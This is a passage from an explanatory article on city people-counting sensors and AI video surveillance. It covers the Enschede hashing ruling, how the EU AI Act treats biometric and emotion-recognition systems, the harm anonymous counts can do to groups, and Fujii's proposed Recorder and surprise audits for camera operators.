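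Enschede challenged the fine in court, and in 2024 the Overijssel district court ruled that the authority had been wrong to impose it. The court's reasoning concerned how the sensor supplier, PFM Intelligence, treated each phone's address. The company hashed the address, which means running it through a formula that always turns the same address into the same code, and then cut off part of the code. The head of PFM Intelligence told Computable that the ruling was a milestone and confirmed that the sensors met strict privacy standards.

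The more of each code the supplier removes, the better people are protected, but the less accurately the system can count different visitors. Suppose 10,000 phones pass in a day. With a million possible codes, about 99% of the phones would have a code to themselves, and anyone with the records could follow that code from box to box. With only 1,000 codes, about ten phones would share each one, which would mix up their trails, but the system could never count more than 1,000 different visitors.

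The ruling is of limited help to a city that counts with cameras, because it comes from a district court and concerns devices that never record what anyone looks like. A camera first captures a recognisable image, so the GDPR applies at least until that image is deleted. After that, a simple counting camera may hold less data than Enschede did, because it drops each person's temporary label when they leave the view. A camera that keeps appearance embeddings is much closer to Enschede's boxes, because the system can use the embeddings to find the same person again at the next corner.

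### Where the AI Act puts these systems

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. It bans some uses and classes others as "high-risk", which means they must meet requirements such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. For cameras, most of the rules depend on whether the software uses biometric data, meaning data derived from a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as their face or way of walking.

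| System | Banned | High-risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote biometric identification, which matches people at a distance against a stored database | Live use by police in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or stopping a terrorist attack | Most other uses |
| Biometric categorisation, which sorts people by bodily features | Inferring an individual's race, religion, political opinions, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation | Sorting by other sensitive or protected characteristics |
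| Emotion recognition, which infers emotions or intentions from biometric data | Workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons | Elsewhere |

The exceptions for live police identification apply only where national law permits them, and the CNIL says that French law does not authorise biometric identification in public space.

Plain counting appears on neither list. Software that counts heads, measures density or tracks a person within one camera's view under a temporary label doesn't identify anyone. However, the Act treats safety components in road traffic management as high-risk, which might include a camera that keeps traffic stopped until a slow pedestrian has crossed.

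Behaviour alerts are harder to classify. A recital in the Act's preamble says that merely detecting an obvious gesture or movement is not emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. An alert that treats a raised arm as a call for help would therefore fall outside the category. Transport for London first chose the raised arm as a sign of aggression, and a station in the EU that did the same would find it harder to argue that it was only detecting a gesture. An alert for a long wait on a platform probably falls outside the definition, even if it is meant to find people considering suicide, because it uses only position and elapsed time. When police use an alert to evaluate an individual while detecting crime, it may count as profiling, which is high-risk on separate grounds.

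Tracking people by gait uses biometric data, since the way someone walks is a behavioural characteristic. It becomes remote biometric identification if the software compares the gait with a database to establish identity. If the software only recognises an unnamed person from one camera to the next, a court would have to decide whether a temporary store of gaits is such a database. Matching people by their coats seems to fall outside the biometric rules because clothing isn't part of the body, although the GDPR still applies. In practice, clothing and body are difficult to separate, because an embedding summarises the whole figure and even its developer may not know how much of it comes from each.

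The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its original eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It postponed the duties for most of the high-risk uses described here, including those in law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. It left the existing bans in force and added two more that apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

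In December 2026, a police force in the EU therefore may not run live face recognition in a square unless an exception applies, but the supplier of an emotion recognition system for the same square has another year before the high-risk duties apply. During that year, the GDPR and the police directive still govern any personal data the system processes. In France, the government has chosen the CNIL to supervise many of the high-risk systems, including biometric ones. In its annual report, the CNIL noted that Parliament still had to confirm the choice and that its own six-person AI department would need more staff.

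### When anonymous numbers harm a group

If a sensor counts about 12 people in a park at two in the morning, the city could respond by opening a toilet or locking the gates. The total is anonymous either way, and the French rules for statistics require later decisions to rest on anonymous results. This protects each person from a decision based on their own data, but the city can still use the total to decide to lock everyone out.

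People can't use the GDPR to challenge an anonymous total. The law gives them the right to see and correct data about themselves and to object to its processing, but the total isn't about any one of them. If a detector misses a third of wheelchair users and a crossing falls short of the count it needs as a result, no wheelchair user can demand a correction under the GDPR, because the duty to keep data accurate covers only personal data. Students in San Diego examined whether pedestrian flows could reveal a homeless encampment. An anonymous map that did so could lead to the encampment's removal without breaching the GDPR.

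Governments have long based decisions on counts of people. Cities close schools and reroute buses using census totals, which no resident can veto. If a decision is unfair, residents can vote, protest or sue under equality law. These remedies are less useful to people who sleep in parks and teenagers who gather there, because they have little political influence. Equality law also protects some groups better than others, and a claimant would have to know that a count influenced the decision.

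The law leaves some room to consider effects on groups. The CNIL recognised in its 2022 position that the risks depend on the place and the kinds of people exposed, so a city could consider groups in its written risk assessment before it installs a sensor. The AI Act requires public bodies to consider which groups a system is likely to affect, but only for certain high-risk systems, which don't include plain counting. The Act's ban on some forms of crime prediction concerns predictions about individuals, so it doesn't cover a forecast of trouble in a certain square on Friday.

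As a modest remedy, cities could publish the thresholds that trigger a decision and the detector's recall for different groups. A wheelchair user could then at least argue that the count was wrong. For sensitive places such as encampments, publishing the counts themselves could do more harm than good.

### Who can check the software

All these legal distinctions depend on what the software does, which people on the street cannot see and operators may not keep track of. The CNIL found that some interior ministry services had received BriefCam's face recognition through a software update, although the ministry had stated in its instructions that using it was illegal. The regulator started its inspections only after the news site Disclose reported on the software.

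Campaigners have also struggled to find out which cities use such programs. La Quadrature du Net's *What is “AI Video Surveillance”?* (2022) identified at least fifty French cities, with a guess that the true number was above a hundred. The regulator can't inspect them all, since it had 303 staff in 2025 and carried out 323 inspections, covering everything from phone apps to hospitals.

Zorz (2026) reports in *Who watches the AI watching your street?* that Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan, proposes unannounced audits. Fujii designed them for streets with enough cameras to follow people and vehicles continuously, which is far more intrusive than counting. The city would run its AI behind a firewall managed by an independent body called the Recorder. Before any output left the system, the operator would declare which cameras it came from, what period it covered and what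 it was for. The Recorder would check this declaration against the law and enter its decision in a tamper-resistant log. It would never see the output, so it would not become another place where footage could leak.

The Recorder therefore can't tell whether a declaration is true. An operator could declare a search for a missing child and use the footage for something else. To catch this, auditors would arrive without warning and compare what the operator had declared with what had actually left the system. Penalties would range from administrative sanctions to criminal liability and public disclosure. For these to deter misuse, Fujii argues, the expected cost has to exceed the benefit:

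chance of being caught × penalty > gain from misuse

If auditors check one output in 50 and always recognise a false declaration, the penalty must exceed €500,000 to deter a misuse worth €10,000. A city would pay that fine with its residents' money, which is a good reason to hold individual officials liable as well.

Zorz points out several weaknesses. An operator who got around the firewall would leave no record for an auditor to find. The Recorder could come under the influence of the operators it supervises, and no existing institution is an obvious choice for the role. Fujii suggests a court, or a body between the courts and the administration, with several parties overseeing it. A city with discriminatory rules could also pass every audit, because the audits wouldn't test whether the rules are fair. The audits wouldn't help the people in the park at two in the morning either, because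 the city would have declared that count truthfully.

An inspector might learn a lot about a simple counting sensor from a cruder check, measuring how much data leaves it. An hourly total takes up a few bytes and video takes up millions, so the inspector would soon notice if the sensor was sending video. Alerts and tracks are too small for this check to detect, and finding them would require the kind of audit Fujii has in mind.

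Audits could show that operators obey the rules without showing that residents accept the cameras. By Fujii's standard, people accept being tracked only if they say so and their reason is that they have benefited or at least come to no harm. They must also not have changed their routes, what they look up or say, or whether they attend gatherings. Someone who agrees because the cameras are unavoidable is resigned to them and doesn't meet the standard. In an earlier experiment, Fujii put 11 cameras on streetlight poles and notified all 2,218 households in the area. Residents gave positive opinions, but he didn't measure whether they behaved differently, so the experiment doesn't show acceptance by his standard.

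Fujii expects few people to avoid monitored streets if operators control the information properly, and would use anonymous surveys to check. Surveys can reach people the cameras can't count because they now stay away, but respondents may not notice or admit that they take another street. Observers could also count people by hand on the monitored street and nearby streets, before and after the cameras go up.
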